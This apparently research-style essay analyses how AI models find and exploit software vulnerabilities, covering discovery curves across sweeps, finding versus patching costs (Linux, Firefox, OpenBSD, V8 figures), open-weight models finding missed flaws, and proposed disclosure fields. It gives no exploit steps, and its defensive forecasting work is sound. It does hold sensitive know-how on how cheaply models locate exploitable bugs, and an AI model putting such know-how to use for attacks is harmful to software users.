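The growth models forecast how many severe bugs one more sweep with the old AI model would find. If a new AI model finds many more than that in the same code, after developers have fixed the earlier finds, it is probably on a new discovery curve. This is dangerous because everyone who relied on the old sweep is exposed at once, including organizations that fixed every bug it found.

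*SoK* has a related category, which requires expert accuracy on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Mythos reached it in May 2026, after independent firms had confirmed 90.6 percent of the 1,752 findings they assessed. Anthropic reports that the oldest bug Mythos had found was in OpenBSD and was 27 years old. Two extensions of this category are inferred: replacing the human experts with an earlier AI model, and counting severe finds instead of checking only whether most reports are correct.

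The 2026 figures for OpenAI's models come close to this test. Bot Mutiny reports that GPT-6 Cyber built working exploits for 948 Linux flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol built them for 166 with the same surrounding software. At least 782 of the 948 were flaws that the earlier model had not exploited. Mozilla also gave a high rating to all 81 Firefox flaws that GPT-6 Cyber found after the Mythos sweep, and the model showed that 30 known issues were more serious than Mozilla had thought.

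The most likely cause of a false alarm is that the earlier sweep was too small. Later finds in curl suggest this was true of its single Mythos scan in May. To check, an evaluator can give the old model the same additional budget on the same version of the code. If the old model finds most of the same bugs, the change came from the larger budget. Using one version of the code also excludes bugs that developers added between the sweeps, and using the same software around both models separates the effect of a better model from that of better tools.

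### Finding becomes cheaper faster than fixing

Public cost figures count quite different things:

| Campaign | Cost | Result | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos on OpenBSD | Under $20,000 | 24 to 48 findings, if that is what "several dozen" means | Under $420 to $830 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 on Firefox | About $4,000 | Two crude exploits, with security features switched off | About $2,000 |
| OpenAI's cyber model on Linux | $1.2 million | 948 confirmed privilege-escalation flaws, with patches | About $1,270 |

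Even for a single campaign, the average cost per flaw depends on which flaws are counted. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes the Linux run as a pipeline that finds flaws, confirms them and generates patches. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw. Bot Mutiny reports 1,724 reproduced flaws, 948 of them with working exploits. If the $1.2 million covered all 1,724, each cost about $700. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. Leaving those out of the 948 raises the average to about $1,900.

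*SoK* plots the cost of a validated finding and of an accepted patch up to October 2026. Its sources for findings include the OpenAI run, a study of flaws in blockchain contracts, and a US government competition in which the organizers planted bugs. Because the targets differ, a fall in the cost per finding could come from easier targets as well as from better or cheaper models. Its sources for patches include the same competition, a report on defects in AI-written patches, and a post by the security company Endor Labs, which says in the title that better models are making patch review more expensive.

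In the projection, the costs of finding and patching a bug both soon fall 4.7-fold a year. This is optimistic for two reasons. First, the remaining bugs may be harder to find. If the effort needed per bug rose fourfold in a year, a 4.7-fold fall in the price of that effort would cut the cost per finding by only 15 percent. Second, getting a fix accepted takes people's time, which does not become cheaper when tokens do.

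Pesoli and colleagues' cost model shows how much the second assumption matters. Let h_r be the hours spent preparing the patch and tests for each confirmed bug, and h_t the hours that maintainers spend prioritizing and reviewing it, with hourly costs w_r and w_t. Dividing their total costs by the number of confirmed bugs gives

cost per accepted fix = cost per confirmed finding + h_r·w_r + h_t·w_t.

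For example, suppose a finding costs $1,280 and the repair work costs another $1,000, so an accepted fix costs $2,280. If the cost of finding falls 4.7-fold in a year and the cost of repair does not change, a finding will cost about $270, which is 79 percent less, and an accepted fix will cost about $1,270, which is 44 percent less.

Comparing the cost of finding a bug with the total cost of fixing it gives an almost useless signal, because the total includes the cost of finding the bug. Discovery costs will fall proportionally faster than total costs whenever finding becomes cheaper and repair work does not. A better comparison is between the cost per confirmed severe bug and the cost of the repair work alone. The danger is a growing backlog of bugs that people have found but not fixed, while attackers pay only to find them. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is moving toward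 maintainers, and *SoK* plots the two costs together. Treating the gap between their trends as a warning is an inference from Faghani's queue of unfixed bugs.

The gap does no harm if the team can still fix bugs as fast as they arrive, so a false alarm is most likely when the team has spare capacity. AI may also reduce the repair work. *SoK* reports that OpenAI's Defense Factory, a repair pipeline for partner organizations, had to undo only 0.53 percent of its fixes. Forecasters therefore need to check the cost signal against the number of confirmed severe bugs waiting for a fix.

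Token prices leave out the cost of checking reports. In Anthropic's early work on Firefox, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, of which Mozilla accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking such reports would cost between $255 and $2,545 per accepted vulnerability, assuming an expert spends half an hour to two hours on each report. Smith (2026), in *Contrast Security*, relays a security vendor's more extreme estimate of $315 in tokens to scan two million lines of code and $128,000 to sort through the results. An attacker can avoid some of this checking by stopping at the first report that works, but a defender has to judge every report that might be real.

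The steepest published fall in the cost of finding a bug comes from tests on a single bug. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* describes tests of seven generally available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The best early model failed to find it in a run that cost $350. A later model found it for $43 in July 2026, and another for about $4 in September. If the cost kept falling tenfold every two months, it would fall a millionfold in a year, so the drop seems to reflect models becoming able to find this particular bug more than a general trend. Xint, which sells vulnerability testing, also knew that the flaw was there. As Pesoli and colleagues point out, recovering a known bug is much easier than finding an unknown one.

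### Openly available models find what defenders missed

An evaluator could take code that defenders had searched with the strongest restricted models, apply the defenders' fixes, and search it again with the best open-weight models. If the second search found severe vulnerabilities, it would show that the defenders' head start had failed to protect that code, and that anyone with enough computing power could find the remaining flaws.

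Even a model no better than the defender's should find some bugs the defender missed. If both sides search equally hard with the same method, the earlier formula gives m(2t) − m(t) such bugs. The warning sign is a count well above what the defender's own model would find in another campaign of the same size. This baseline and the warning sign come from reasoning about overlap, not from a published test.

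Open-weight models find real flaws. *SoK* reports that Chrome confirmed vulnerabilities found by an agent using Kimi K2.5 in April 2026. In October, 94.5 percent of the reports on one production code base from a system using DeepSeek V4 Pro proved correct. Neither result shows whether a stronger model had already searched the code and missed those flaws.

The DeepBinary results suggest that such misses are common among models. Kim and colleagues examined 110 findings that still crashed Windows nine months after the tested build. In 77 cases, another model had already inspected the faulty function at the same point in its token budget and never reported a bug there. A model could therefore find a bug that a stronger one had missed, even if it found far fewer bugs overall.

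A bug that the defender appears to have missed may be one it found months ago and has not fixed. This is probably the most likely false alarm, given how many reports are waiting for maintainers. To check for it, the evaluator would need to compare the new finds with the defender's private list. A match would still mean that users were in danger, but the defender would need to fix bugs faster rather than search for them better.

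### Why more bugs need not mean more harm

All four signals depend on which bugs are counted. An attacker can use the 948 Linux flaws only after finding some other way to run programs on the machine. The two Firefox exploits in the cost table worked only in a test with security features removed, and Firefox's other defenses would have stopped them. Pesoli and colleagues contrast the exploits' cost of about $2,000 each with the $5 million to $7 million that one broker offered in 2024 for attacks on iPhones, but that offer was for exclusive attacks that worked reliably on real phones.

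Whether attackers can reach a flaw matters as much as how severe it is. A two-week-old flaw that attackers can reach over the internet may be far more dangerous than a twenty-year-old faulty check that no outsider can trigger. Pesoli and colleagues therefore consider a bug's age a poor measure of danger, although old severe bugs are still useful evidence that earlier searches missed something.

Most vulnerabilities are also never used in a known attack. By the end of 2025, the company VulnCheck had confirmed attacks on only about 1 percent of the vulnerabilities with CVE records from that year. Attackers often have easier methods. In Verizon's 2025 figures, they got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 20 percent of breaches and by misusing login details in 22 percent. Doubling the supply of vulnerabilities would not double the number of breaches if attackers can buy a stolen password for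 less than it costs to exploit a vulnerability.

These figures cover only the attacks that investigators detect. Governments, brokers and private research groups have searched widely used software for decades without publishing what they found. Attackers may therefore have known about a newly published bug for years, and fixing it may do more good than its severity score suggests. An attacker's own discovery curve could also rise steeply without adding any public records, so a lack of warning signs in public data is weak evidence of safety.

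### What outsiders would need to see

Pesoli and colleagues propose 16 pieces of information that every report on an AI bug-finding campaign should include:

| Purpose | Proposed fields |
|---|---|
| Counting bugs | Raw candidates; candidates after removing duplicates; reports submitted; findings accepted; reports reviewed per accepted finding |
| Judging harm | Severity; whether an attacker could exploit each finding; supporting evidence, such as inputs that reproduce the bug |
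| Measuring the search | Number of runs and cost of failed ones; computing and tool costs; time to the first useful finding; engineering work on the surrounding software |
| Measuring checking and repair | Hours spent confirming bugs; hours spent assessing impact; maintainers' review hours; status of patches and tests |

With these fields, outsiders could calculate the cost per accepted vulnerability and the number of fixes per hour of maintainers' time. The fields would also make it harder to present many unchecked reports as many bugs.

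However, Pesoli and colleagues suggest that laboratories could publish the figures as totals for each campaign, and a total gives only one point on a discovery curve. Outsiders would need to know how much effort was spent before each confirmed find to draw the rest of the curve, and how many runs found each bug to estimate how much a search missed. Comparing two models would also require the exact version of the code, a record of earlier sweeps and fixes, and a description of the tools each model used. A laboratory could replace the bugs' names with arbitrary numbers without affecting any of these calculations.

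There are good reasons to withhold some of this. Naming a program with many unfixed flaws shows attackers where to look, and the PHP case showed how much such a hint can help. A table of costs by target would show them which software was cheapest to search. Details of the tools around a model could help people get much better results from public models. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about such misuse.

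These arguments apply most strongly to unfixed targets, exploit details and tool design, and less to a curve that combines many targets, especially when a company has already announced its total cost and number of finds. A laboratory could publish the combined curve at once, release figures for each program after most users had installed the fixes, and let an independent evaluator check the full records in the meantime. Attackers could still use the combined curve to judge whether a larger budget was likely to find more vulnerabilities, but defenders need the same information to decide how long to keep searching.
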